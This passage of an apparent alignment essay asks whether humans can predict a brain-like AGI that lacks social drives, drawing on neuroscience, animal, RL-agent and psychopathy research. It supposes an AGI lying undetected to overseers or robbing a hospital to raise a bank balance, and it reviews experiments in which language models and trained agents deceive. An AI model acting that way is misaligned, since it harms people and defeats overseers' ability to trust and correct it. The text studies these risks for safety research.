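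Because people would have built the AGI, its overseers could read its reward function, which nobody can do with a human, and run a copy of it in a test. Stich and Nichols point out that an engineer who only imagines a wind tunnel has to remember how the plane behaves, whereas an engineer with a real one can watch. A running copy of an AGI would be like the real wind tunnel, and the overseer's feelings about lying would not affect what the copy did. Cannell's simulated worlds would use this method, though only on agents kept ignorant of modern technology.

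Some autistic people say they understand others more deliberately. A reader of *Sympathetic Minds* who has Asperger's syndrome reported no particular problem with empathy or sympathy, but said it was possibly less automatic and "more of a conscious action". Another reader suspected from experience that such understanding could be an illusion. The first comment is a single tentative report and doesn't show that the reader used an explicit model, because people can also simulate on purpose. Studies of people whose drives differ are a better test.

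Explicit rules have exceptions, and people may use simulation to spot them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Little Jimmy, who is happy every time he finds a dollar. Anyone who knows this can predict his mood without simulating him. But people also recognise situations in which finding a dollar would not make him happy, perhaps by imagining being Jimmy, so they might be using simulation in the background to check whether the rule applies.

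This check could do harm when applied to a machine. Suppose an overseer knows the rule that an AGI will do whatever raises a certain bank balance. If the overseer thinks of a plan to rob a hospital, they might feel that the machine surely wouldn't go that far. That feeling would come from the overseer's own drives, and it would add an exception that isn't in the machine's reward function. To benefit from the rule, the overseer would have to keep applying it even when its predictions went against common sense.

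### Correcting for the missing drives

As a compromise, someone can work out what they would do themselves, then adjust the answer using what they know about the other person. Goldman allows for this in his account of how people predict one another. Whether simulation would work on a brain-like AGI depends largely on whether an overseer could make similar adjustments for drives that the overseer lacks.

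A simple calculation shows how accurate the correction would have to be. Let m be how much better lying is than telling the truth for the machine's goals. The machine will lie if m is positive. An overseer who simulates the choice also feels some shame, which lowers the value of lying by s. The overseer knows about this problem and adds a correction, c. Their estimate is:

m − s + c

The prediction will be right if the correction c differs from s by less than the size of m. Suppose m is 2 and s is 5. Without a correction the estimate is −3, so the overseer wrongly expects the truth. A correction of 4 raises the estimate to 1, which gives the right answer, but a correction of 2 isn't enough.

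Assuming the worst can also lead to mistakes. If m is −1, the machine has no reason to lie, but an overseer who corrects by 7 will get an estimate of 1 and expect a lie. A rough correction is enough when a great deal depends on the choice, but in close cases the overseer would need to know fairly precisely how much their own shame had affected the answer.

The calculation also works only if the overseer has thought of the lie. If shame keeps them from considering it, they have no estimate to correct. They would need some other way to find the plans they don't think of themselves.

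Yudkowsky suggests that people who want to understand how a truly unsympathetic mind sees a human should imagine themselves as a useful machine with levers on it, like a saw. Some levers make the machine produce coins, and others might make it fire a bullet. The other mind wants to find out which levers to pull, and in what order. People already deal with tools without sympathy or shame, so this may be easier than trying to suppress those feelings while thinking about a person. The exercise could help an overseer imagine how an AGI might treat people, but the overseer would still need to know what the AGI wanted the coins for.

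Correcting a simulation takes effort, even when one human is simulating another. People often assume that others know what they know, and simulation theorists explain this as a failure to keep one's own beliefs out of the simulation. People usually discover the mistake when something surprising happens. In one of Gordon's examples, an observer sees someone who is looking at a phone walk calmly into a deep puddle. The observer realises that the person hadn't noticed the puddle, and corrects the simulation.

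An overseer might not get such a clear signal from an AGI. If they expected it to be honest and it told a lie that nobody detected, its behaviour would look as they had predicted. They would have no reason to change their correction, and might trust their next prediction more.

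## Whether social motives are built in or learned: evidence from brains and artificial agents

An overseer needs to know whether an AGI lacks social instincts before trying to correct for their absence. Byrnes expects an AGI to lack them unless programmers write them in, while Millidge and Cannell give learning a larger role in producing social motives. Studies of brains give clues about where the social motives of people and animals come from. Experiments on artificial agents are less realistic, but the experimenters know every drive the agent started with.

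### Cell types in the two subsystems

If evolution built many drives and reactions into the steering subsystem, that part of the brain should contain a lot of specialised machinery. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that it does. Their paper is a review based mainly on mouse brain atlases. They also credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so their agreement with him is not independent.

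*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023), the *Nature* paper that Marblestone cited, is one of the atlases. The team took samples from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice and recorded which genes were active in 4.39 million cell nuclei. A program sorted the nuclei into groups and kept splitting the groups as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the parts. This produced 4,998 clusters, 97 per cent of them made up of neurons. The team then measured gene activity in slices of another mouse's brain to find where each type of cell was. The midbrain had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which form the lower brainstem.

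The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons than these regions but fewer types. Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law that relates the number of cell types in a region, T, to its number of neurons, N:

T = cNᵇ

They find that b is below 1 for regions in the learning subsystem and above 1 for those in the steering subsystem. If the values were 0.2 and 1.2, for example, a region with ten times as many neurons as another in the same subsystem would have only about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem, but about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem.

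Chen and Macosko think this is because the cortex can store more knowledge by adding copies of the same circuit, much as engineers add parameters to a neural network. An innate reaction needs its own parts. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order, with adjustments for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach.

This is a reasonable explanation, but the cell counts don't establish it. A cluster is a group of cells with similar gene activity, and two clusters may do nearly the same job. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,322 clusters in the mouse brain. It also reports that the ventral part, which includes the hypothalamus, has more types than the dorsal part, but that its types are more closely related to each other. The size of the contrast therefore depends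 on how finely researchers divide similar cells.

Evolution could also have stored knowledge in the connections between cortical cells of the same type, so the numbers in these atlases are consistent with inherited cortical modules.

The counts also don't show that any of the variety in the steering subsystem is for social drives, since much of it may be for functions like swallowing and breathing. Chen and Macosko write that compassion, social bonding and curiosity are also innate drives in the steering subsystem. Their view conflicts with that of Hawkins, who links the older parts of the brain with base motives, but a list of cell types can't show which view is right.

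The anatomical pattern seems to hold in people. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* sorts more than three million cell nuclei from three donors into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the researchers were surprised to find many more types of neuron in the brainstem and hypothalamus than in the cortex.

Electrical stimulation gives more direct evidence about motives. Chen and Macosko cite case studies in which stimulating a person's midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases suggest the steering subsystem helps produce social feelings in humans. But stimulation also gave some people déjà vu, which is not a drive and presumably involves memory. An adult's shame may likewise depend on years of learning, even if the electrode is in an inherited circuit.

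### Social drives in animals

Researchers have found circuits for some social drives in mice. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk reports that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead a mouse to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different hypothalamic circuit that controls mating by combining the animal's internal state with social contact. Both drives look innate. However, an animal can want company without caring how its companions are doing, so neither circuit is evidence of inherited empathic concern.

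Parental care is closer to concern for others. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. In 2014, Dulac's laboratory reported that switching on a group of neurons in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, stopped these males from attacking pups and made them groom them. Destroying the same neurons impaired parental care in both sexes. The males did not have to learn to value pups first, which is good evidence for an inherited circuit, though only in mice and only for care of the young.

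The biology behind such a drive can be hard to identify. Prairie voles form lasting bonds with their mates, and experiments with drugs had convinced many researchers that these bonds depend on the hormone oxytocin. In 2023, Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and their colleagues used gene editing to breed voles without the oxytocin receptor. The voles still preferred their partners to strangers and raised their young. This doesn't show that bonding is a learned motive, because the voles may have inherited several mechanisms that can each support it, or their brains may have compensated as they developed. But an engineer who copied the best-known part of a biological drive might copy a part that the drive doesn't need. Pair bonding also involves some learning, because a vole inherits the capacity to bond but has to learn who its partner is.

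Experience can strongly affect whom a rat helps. In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Peggy Mason and their colleagues reported that rats would free a trapped stranger of their own strain but not one of an unfamiliar strain. After living with a single rat of the other strain, they also freed strangers of that strain. The researchers then had mothers of another strain raise some rats from birth. As adults, these rats helped rats of the strain they had grown up with but not rats of their own.

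These rats learned whom to help, but the experiment doesn't show why they wanted to help anyone. Byrnes could say that they inherited a concern for friends and learned who their friends were. The result fits less well with Millidge's prediction that animals empathise most with those who resemble them, since the fostered rats ignored their own strain. But rats don't see themselves in mirrors, so a rat may form its idea of itself from the rats around it.

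Songbirds are a clearer example of a drive that depends on learning. According to the essay in Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note was closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The wish to copy a song appears to be innate, but the bird learns which song to copy. In Byrnes's account, human pride works in much the same way, but these animal experiments don't test that in people.

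### Perceiving hunger and being affected by it

Researchers can add a drive to one artificial agent, leave it out of another and keep everything else the same. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) uses this method to test whether an agent would feed a hungry partner just because it could perceive the hunger. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes the experiments more fully and adds one in which the agent must learn to read its partner's state.

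In the simplest task, one agent controls all the food and its partner can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of falling to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. At each step, the agent with the food either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets its partner's energy to high. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

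The agent's reward is the amount by which its need, D, falls from one step to the next. D is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. In some versions of the experiment, Yoshida and Man coupled the agent to its partner by adding half of the partner's need:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Suppose the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the agent passes the food, it takes a 10 per cent risk that its own need will rise by about 2.94, an average rise of 0.29. Without coupling, it gets nothing in return, but with a coupling weight of 0.5 on its partner's need, it values the partner's recovery at 0.5 × 2.94, or 1.47. Counting only this one step, the agent does better by passing the food whenever that weight is above 0.1.

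Yoshida and Man trained 20 agents in each of four conditions, which varied whether an agent could perceive its partner's energy and whether it was coupled to that energy. Only the coupled agents learned to keep their partners alive. Coupled agents that could not perceive their partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those that could perceive it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

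The agents that perceived another agent's hunger without being coupled to it had predictive information but no concern, and they did not share. This is unsurprising, because Yoshida and Man had already worked out that an uncoupled agent could never gain by sharing in this task.

In a later task, two agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Each agent therefore had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive, but uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help. The learning method may partly explain this. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the method gave a reward 500 steps away less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. An agent that planned further ahead might have learned to protect its partner out of self-interest.

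In the added experiment, an agent had to infer its partner's energy from the partner's outward expression, which was represented by five numbers. Both agents produced expressions by the same fixed rule. The agent learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner. This is a simple form of the mindreading that simulation theorists describe, and it works because the two agents share the rule.

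The table shows how many steps both agents survived, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, in a task where one agent had to carry food along a corridor.

| What the agent had | Trained to read expressions | Reading left random |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of its partner's expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Coupling | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

A partner that began at its ideal energy level and never got food would survive about 333 steps, so the uncoupled agents apparently left their partners to starve. Replacing the raw expression with the agent's inference about its partner's energy made little difference. Coupled agents often helped even when their reading of expressions was random, which Yoshida and Man did not expect and could not fully explain.

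These results support Byrnes's claim that an agent can learn to read others without coming to care about them. They test Millidge's theory that concern spills over from an agent's own rewards less strongly, because the agents received information about their partners through separate inputs. This made it easy to tell a partner's hunger from their own, so any spillover would probably have faded quickly.

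### Making self and other overlap

Researchers can also make a network represent itself and others more similarly. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues did this with three language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in who was involved, such as suggesting a room to yourself or to Bob, and trained each model to make its internal activity at one layer more similar for the two prompts.

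In the main test, the model has the goal of stealing an expensive object, and a burglar called Bob asks which room the object is in. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it sent Bob to the room with a cheap object. They fine-tuned each model five times and tested every version on 250 examples.

| Model | Deceptive answers at first | When asked to be honest | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
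| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models lost little or no general ability and could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When asked where Bob believed an object was, two of them were always right and the largest was right 95 per cent of the time.

The effect did not always carry over to new situations. In a treasure-hunt story, fine-tuning eliminated deception in the two larger models, but Mistral still deceived in 99.7 per cent of cases. An earlier version of the paper reported that Mistral's deceptive answers fell from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent, so its starting rate seems to depend on the details of the test.

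The change in Gemma's internal activity is also hard to interpret. Its overlap did not increase on the measure the researchers used for the other models, and they found an increase only in a different set of layers.

A model can also pass this test without caring about Bob. Someone choosing a room for themselves would pick the one with the valuable object. Training a model to treat Bob's question like its own should therefore make it name that room, which is also the honest answer. The test doesn't show what the model would do if Bob's goal differed from its own, or if telling the truth would hurt him.

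Even a better test on a language model could not show what an agent trained only by reward, from a blank start, would come to value. Because language models learn from human writing, a model that acts kindly may have copied the results of human social instincts without having the underlying drives or developing concern from rewards of its own. A model that deceives Bob is equally uninformative, because it was prompted to want the object and human stories contain many thieves who lie. In both cases, the experiment can't remove the influence of human drives on the training data. Such experiments can show that engineers are able to find and alter the way a network represents self and other, which might be useful in a brain-like AGI.

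Carauleanu and colleagues also tested small agents that had learned by reward and had never seen human text. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, while a red agent did not and followed the blue one. The researchers had trained the blue agent to lure the red agent to the wrong landmark by rewarding it when the red agent went there. They then kept this reward but added a penalty for low overlap. Over eight random seeds, the blue agent came to behave much more like an agent with no reward for deception.

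Another possible explanation for this is how they measured overlap. They compared the blue agent's activity when the red agent was out of range with its activity in the same scene edited to put the red agent nearby. Making the activity in the two cases more alike could teach the blue agent to act as though the red one weren't there. It would then stop setting traps but be no better at helping. To preserve the blue agent's abilities, the researchers added a second penalty that kept its movements close to what they had been, which may have limited this effect.

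The experimenters also added the overlap penalty themselves, so the result doesn't show that concern develops by default. In the earlier hug calculation, spillover lasted if the learner could not tell who was getting the hug. Overlap training deliberately removes some of that information. A useful next step would be to remove the penalty, let the agent keep learning from the deceptive reward, and see whether it starts setting traps again.

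### Using one's own machinery to predict

In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) criticise the overlap method for relying mainly on intuition and on finding the right representations inside a network. They instead propose letting an agent use its own decision-making machinery to recognise and predict other agents.

They first trained an agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. A copy of its network then watched an expert that had learned a different game, reaching an edge of the grid. The observer did not get the expert's rewards or a label identifying which moving object was the expert, and the scene included a decoy that moved at random. The observer assumed that an agent somewhat like itself was acting, and adjusted its estimate of what that agent valued to try to explain what it saw. After 35 episodes of training, it could play the expert's game far better than a random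 player and almost as well as the expert.

In this experiment, one agent learned to predict another with a different reward function by reusing much of its own machinery and changing the values. A human overseer would need to do the same with a brain-like AGI. But both agents had the same architecture, and their world was tiny and fully visible. The experiment also didn't include an observer that started from scratch, so it doesn't show how much reusing the machinery helped.

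The prediction did not make the observer care about the expert. Kuhn and colleagues call the task "purely epistemic", meaning that the observer only has to find out what the expert is doing. They hope to build a system that combines its own goals with those it infers in others, but they would have to add a rule for combining them.

### Mirror neurons without reward

Millidge uses mirror neurons as evidence that brains naturally represent self and others in overlapping ways. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for a similar pattern in small networks that played a game with two characters, Frog and Toad. If either character runs out of energy, neither can advance, but each can give energy to the other.

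Wyrick wrote a rule for choosing the best move in this game, applied it to about six million game states and trained the networks to predict the moves it chose, rather than having them learn from reward. They learned to help because helping was sometimes the best move under the rule. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent would develop a motive to help.

Wyrick measured whether the same artificial neurons responded to both characters' distress. Each neuron's score was the smaller of two increases in its average activity, one when Frog was in distress and the other when Toad was. In one network, for example, a neuron's activity rose from 0.003 to 0.054 for Frog and to 0.039 for Toad, so its score was about 0.037. Several neurons in that network responded to both characters.

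Wyrick's input design may partly explain this. The number 9 stood for distress in both characters and was the largest number in that part of the input. A neuron that simply responded to large numbers there would have looked like a mirror neuron.

The mirror pattern was strongest early in training and weakened as the networks' predictions improved. This resembles Byrnes's prediction that a learner separates self from other as it corrects its mistakes. But the networks were predicting moves, not estimating rewards, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

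Wyrick also found that the four strongest mirror neurons fed mainly into a unit that protected Frog by making it leap away from rough ground. One route to helping relied entirely on neurons that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's, while another combined those neurons with mirror neurons. So a network that represents self and other in the same way can still use that representation for self-preservation.

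### An experiment that could decide the matter

The animal studies make it likely that some social drives in mammals are innate and that experience determines whom they apply to. The agent experiments show that a simple reward for another's welfare can produce helping, and that perceiving the other's need is not enough in the tasks tried so far. Nobody has yet shown lasting concern in an agent that learned from scratch without such a reward, but nobody has tested the spillover theory under the conditions most favorable to it either.

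A fairer test would use an agent with a learned world model and a learned reward model, trained entirely by reward. It would have needs such as hunger and an aversion to pain, and it would live among others whose signs of need looked much like its own. Its reward function would contain no term for the others. At first the others would be able to return favours. Later they would lose this ability, and the agent would have to give up food to help them. The experimenters would measure how much it gave up, and would continue training long enough for mistaken values to fade.

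Byrnes would expect the agent to stop helping soon after the favours stopped. Millidge would expect some concern for others to appear before the agent had received any favours, and to last long enough for designers to strengthen it. If Barnett is right that people turn useful cooperation into principles, an agent that learned similarly might keep helping after it stopped benefiting. Cannell would expect an agent without an altruism component to help only while the others gave it more control over its future.

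A second group of agents would have the circuit that Byrnes proposes, in which a predictor responds to another's feelings but stops learning while it does so. If only this group kept helping, that would be strong evidence that the circuit, or something like it, is necessary in such a learner. If both groups kept helping, that would count against Byrnes's fourth premise, because ordinary learning would have supplied a substitute for social instincts.

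Success in a small simulated world would not guarantee the same result in an AGI or show how humans acquired their motives. To study how humans acquired them, neuroscientists would first have to find the neurons that Byrnes predicts. They could then silence those neurons from birth in some animals, and in others only after the animals had grown up among companions. If the second group still helped their companions but the first group never started to, the circuit would be needed to acquire concern but not to keep it.

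## Whether predicting people requires sharing their drives: evidence from human studies

If an AGI has no social instincts, people will have to predict a mind that lacks some of their own drives. Nobody can yet test how well they can do that with an AGI, but people differ from one another in somewhat similar ways. A few have never felt pain, others feel little concern for anyone else, and everyone is thirsty only some of the time. Researchers have measured how such differences affect people's judgements of one another.

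Either the observer or the person being judged may lack the feeling. Someone who has never felt pain may have to judge how much another person is hurting, or a thirsty person may have to judge someone who isn't thirsty. An overseer would be more like the thirsty person, with drives that the machine lacks. Most of the research is about observers who lack a feeling that others have, so it is less directly relevant to an overseer, but it gives some idea of how much people can learn about a feeling without having it.

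### Judging a pain one has never felt

A rare nerve disorder leaves some people unable to feel pain from birth. In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2017) claim that these people cannot empathise with someone in pain. In their view, empathising means imagining another person's feeling, and people can only imagine feelings similar to ones they have had.

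The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues had already tested 12 such patients in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients did not flinch or grimace at prolonged pinpricks, strong pressure, or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. The researchers compared the patients' judgements of other people's pain with those of a control group who felt pain normally.

*Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006) describes the tasks. In one, the patients answered a questionnaire about how much various events would hurt, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Another used pictures of faces. In a third, the patients watched videos of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar, and rated the pain from 1 to 10. The videos did not show the victims' faces or include cries.

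| What the patients judged | How they compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Painful events described in words | About the same |
| Facial expressions of pain | About the same |
| Accidents with no visible or audible sign of pain | Lower and more varied ratings, with less distress at watching |

A likely explanation is that the patients had learned about pain from other people. They had presumably heard many times that dental drilling hurts, and had seen how people look when they hurt themselves. With the videos they had neither cue and had to judge from the fall itself, whereas the control group could remember their own falls.

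Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions also gave higher pain ratings, but the control group showed no such relationship. This suggests that a general responsiveness to emotion can partly make up for a missing feeling, though 12 patients are too few to be sure. Higher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, because the study compared the patients with other spectators and not with the people who fell. Spectators who have felt pain might overestimate how much a fall hurts.

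Danziger and his colleagues later scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls while they watched injuries and pained faces. According to Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex became active in both groups. Many researchers had taken activity in these areas as a sign that people simulate another's pain with their own pain circuits. But the patients had no experience of pain, so Danziger's team suggested that the activity might instead reflect how upsetting the scenes were.

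Higher empathy scores went with more activity in areas near the middle of the brain that people use to take another's perspective, but only in the patients. Danziger told Science News that the patients' empathy was "far from automatic" (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*). The patients may have related the injuries to emotional pain they had felt, such as grief.

These results don't refute Persson and Savulescu's claim about imagination, because a patient could know that drilling is very painful without being able to imagine what it feels like. But an overseer needs correct predictions, and the patients seem able to make them for many kinds of pain.

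However, they had been learning to do so all their lives, and *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that their brains may also have developed differently to compensate. Experimenters can avoid this problem by briefly dulling ordinary people's pain. Hypnosis that did this also reduced brain responses to other people's pain. Association for Psychological Science's *‘I Feel Your Pain’* describes similar work by Claus Lamm of the University of Vienna. People who had taken a fake painkiller rated both their own electric shocks and those they saw someone else receive as less painful.

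These people had known all their lives how much a shock hurts, but their judgements still shifted when their own pain changed. However, in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, researchers put a fake painkilling gel on the right hands of 45 people. The gel did not reduce their empathy for pictures of injured right hands compared with left ones. Dulling pain generally may therefore affect how people judge others' pain, even if numbing one hand does not affect how they judge injuries to that hand.

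The patients are also an imperfect example of a missing drive, because the fault is in the nerves that carry pain signals to the brain. In Byrnes's terms, their steering subsystem may still be able to treat pain as bad, but it never receives the signal. They also have the other drives that make grief and rejection unpleasant. An AGI without any such drives would have no grief of its own to help it understand the pain of a broken leg.

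### The patient who did not look at the eyes

SM, whom Byrnes uses as an example of an intelligent person with unusual social drives, has damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She could not identify fear in photographs of faces, according to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*. She could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted faces, but not a frightened one. She seemed to feel little fear herself, so some researchers concluded that people recognise fear by simulating it and that SM could not do this.

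Ralph Adolphs and his colleagues later found a simpler explanation. SM did not look at people's eyes, which are especially important for recognising fear. When the researchers told her to look there, she recognised fear as well as other people did, as *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* recounts. The instruction could not have repaired her amygdala, so she must already have known how to interpret the information she had been missing.

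Other patients also count against the idea that recognising fear requires a working amygdala. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that about half of the known patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. Those whose damage occurred later in life generally recognise it well. Adolphs's group suggested that the amygdala helps people learn what fear looks like, but they may not need it after that.

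SM may still be able to feel fear, since she shows a normal range of emotion around other people. Her case is also a flawed test of Byrnes's theory, because he puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem. On his account, her injury damaged some of the learning machinery that the test requires her to share with other people. The injury may have affected what she noticed as well as what she felt.

Her case does show that a failure to understand someone else's feelings can have a simple remedy. An overseer who repeatedly misjudged an AGI might likewise be looking at the wrong evidence. But Adolphs could tell SM where to look because other people already knew how to recognise a frightened face, and at first nobody would have that experience with a new kind of machine.

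### Understanding people without much concern for them

The high-functioning sociopaths Byrnes knew seemed to understand other people well, and larger studies suggest that this is at least roughly right. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies in which 7,463 people in total were tested on how well they could work out what others think or feel. People with stronger psychopathic traits did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.126).

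Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other:

(−0.126)² ≈ 0.016

Psychopathic traits account for about 1.6 per cent of the differences in people's scores. The result was similar whether the tests asked about thoughts or feelings. Earlier reviews found corresponding correlations of about 0.5 for schizophrenia and 0.21 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

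A weakness this small is compatible with Byrnes's view that people can understand others without the usual social instincts. But Song and colleagues found no sign that psychopathic people are unusually good at reading others, despite their reputation as manipulators. They suggest that some may rely on assumptions and crude flattery instead of insight.

Psychopathic people may have no weakness in empathy at all. *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025) reviewed 66 studies that measured psychopathy with a standard checklist and found little evidence that psychopathic people's capacity for empathy is different. About 89 per cent of the 1,672 results were not statistically significant.

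Counting results in this way can miss a small effect. Song and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 388 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as weak as theirs. The typical study in their review had only a 22 per cent chance, so most such studies would miss a real effect of that size. But the 2025 review found that studies with more statistical power were more likely to report no effect. If small samples had been hiding a real weakness, studies with more power should have been more likely to find it.

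Psychopathic people differ from others more in how much they share or care about feelings than in how well they understand them. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* combined 477 records and found that people higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on feeling what others feel and 0.22 lower on understanding it. Byrnes would expect a gap in this direction, but concern and understanding aren't completely separate in these results.

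Questionnaires give a similar result. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, found that psychopathy correlated −0.29 with empathic concern and −0.22 with perspective-taking. But their perspective-taking questionnaire measures how much people say they tend to consider other people's points of view. Someone who rarely does this may still be good at it when they have a reason to try.

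### Being able to empathise and doing it unprompted

Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and their colleagues tested this difference by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people. Therapy Toronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes the three parts of the experiment:

1. Participants watched films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers asked them to watch as they would a favourite film.
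2. They saw the same films again, this time trying to feel what one of the people was feeling.
3. The researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, to find out which brain areas responded to the real experience.

In the first part, the offenders activated the brain areas involved in their own actions and feelings less than the control group did. When the researchers asked the offenders to empathise, most of this difference disappeared. Meffert's team concluded that psychopathic people can empathise but are less inclined to do so spontaneously.

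Brain activity is indirect evidence for this. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation "somewhat speculative" because the results are purely neural. The scans did not show whether the offenders judged the feelings correctly or whether they cared about them.

People can respond differently when asked to imagine another person's pain. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 prisoners pictures of injured hands and feet. They told the prisoners to imagine the injuries happening to themselves for some groups of pictures and to someone else for others. The 37 most psychopathic prisoners had typical brain responses when imagining their own pain but unusual ones when imagining someone else's.

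*Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, a later study of 100 female students, found a similar pattern in the brain's electrical activity. The more callous students responded less strongly to pictures of pain when they imagined it happening to another person, but not when they imagined it happening to themselves.

Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Meffert's team asked people to try to feel what someone else was feeling, while Decety's only asked them to imagine that the injury was someone else's. A psychopathic prisoner could follow Decety's instruction without trying to share the pain. Burghart and Mier also describe a study that supports Meffert's result. When 22 people on parole tried to increase their concern for others in pain, activity rose in brain areas linked to shared feeling, including among those with high psychopathy scores.

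These studies may have measured feeling more than prediction, but a similar pattern appears in tests of prediction. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task explicitly requires them to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse when it doesn't. A missing drive might therefore weaken someone's predictions by making them less likely to think about other people.

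Overseers could have the opposite problem if their own shame keeps them from thinking of lies a machine might tell. A standing instruction to list what the machine could gain by lying might help, as instructions helped Meffert's offenders. None of these studies tested this, and Decety's results suggest that small changes in the instruction could matter.

### The same person in a different state

People also misjudge others who share all their drives but are in a different state. Psychologists call this the *hot-cold empathy gap*. "Hot" refers to states such as hunger, pain, fear and sexual arousal, and "cold" to their absence. Someone who has just eaten may underestimate how much hunger will affect them later, and someone who is hungry may overestimate how hungry other people are.

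In an influential 2003 study, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people about being lost without food or water. People who had just exercised and were thirsty expected thirst to bother them more than people who were about to exercise did. Both groups had presumably been thirsty many times before, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the difference.

A later study found the same with cold. *Shivering Liberals, Parched Conservatives*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how researchers in Michigan had people read a news account about a hiker, some at an outdoor bus stop in winter and others in a warm library. The people at the bus stop thought the hiker would be more bothered by the cold. In a second experiment, people who had eaten salty snacks without water thought others would be more bothered by thirst.

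The hiker was a character in a story, so nobody could check which group was right. But the temperature at the bus stop had no bearing on how cold the hiker was, so at least one group's own feelings must have misled them.

People project a need onto others less when their own need has been met. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, made people very thirsty and found that those who had not been able to drink projected thirst onto others more than those who had. People make similar mistakes about their own future wants. Read and van Leeuwen, in *Predicting Hunger*, asked people to choose snacks for later and found that their appetite when choosing influenced what they chose.

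These experiments are closer to an overseer's situation than the studies of pain-insensitive patients are, because a thirsty person attributes an active drive to someone who may not share it. They also show that knowing about a difference isn't always enough to correct for it. Thirsty adults know that other people may not be thirsty, but their own thirst still affects their judgement.

An overseer's bias could be harder to correct than a thirsty person's, because a thirsty person can have a drink and then think again, but nobody can turn off their own Approval Reward. The bias could also be smaller, because mild shame at an imagined lie may be easier to ignore than thirst.

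The Michigan experiments also had a more encouraging result. Some participants read that the hiker was a gay rights activist, while others read about a Republican staffer. *We dont project our visceral states* (Bownds, 2012) reports that people stopped projecting cold or thirst onto someone whose politics opposed their own. In the earlier calculation, *s* was how much an overseer's own shame lowered their estimate of what lying was worth to the machine. The equivalent of *s* fell to about zero when these participants judged a political opponent, without any deliberate correction.

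People might therefore project less onto an AGI if they think of it as very different from themselves, but this would not necessarily improve their predictions. Political opponents get just as cold as allies, and shivering is a useful reminder of what cold is like. An overseer who stopped using their own mind as a guide to the AGI's might lose good predictions about how it learns and plans, along with bad ones about what it wants.

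### Misunderstanding in both directions

Most research on autism and mindreading has asked why autistic people misunderstand others. In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that non-autistic people also find it hard to understand autistic people, because the two groups experience the world differently. If this *double empathy hypothesis* is right, two autistic people should often understand each other better than an autistic and a non-autistic person do.

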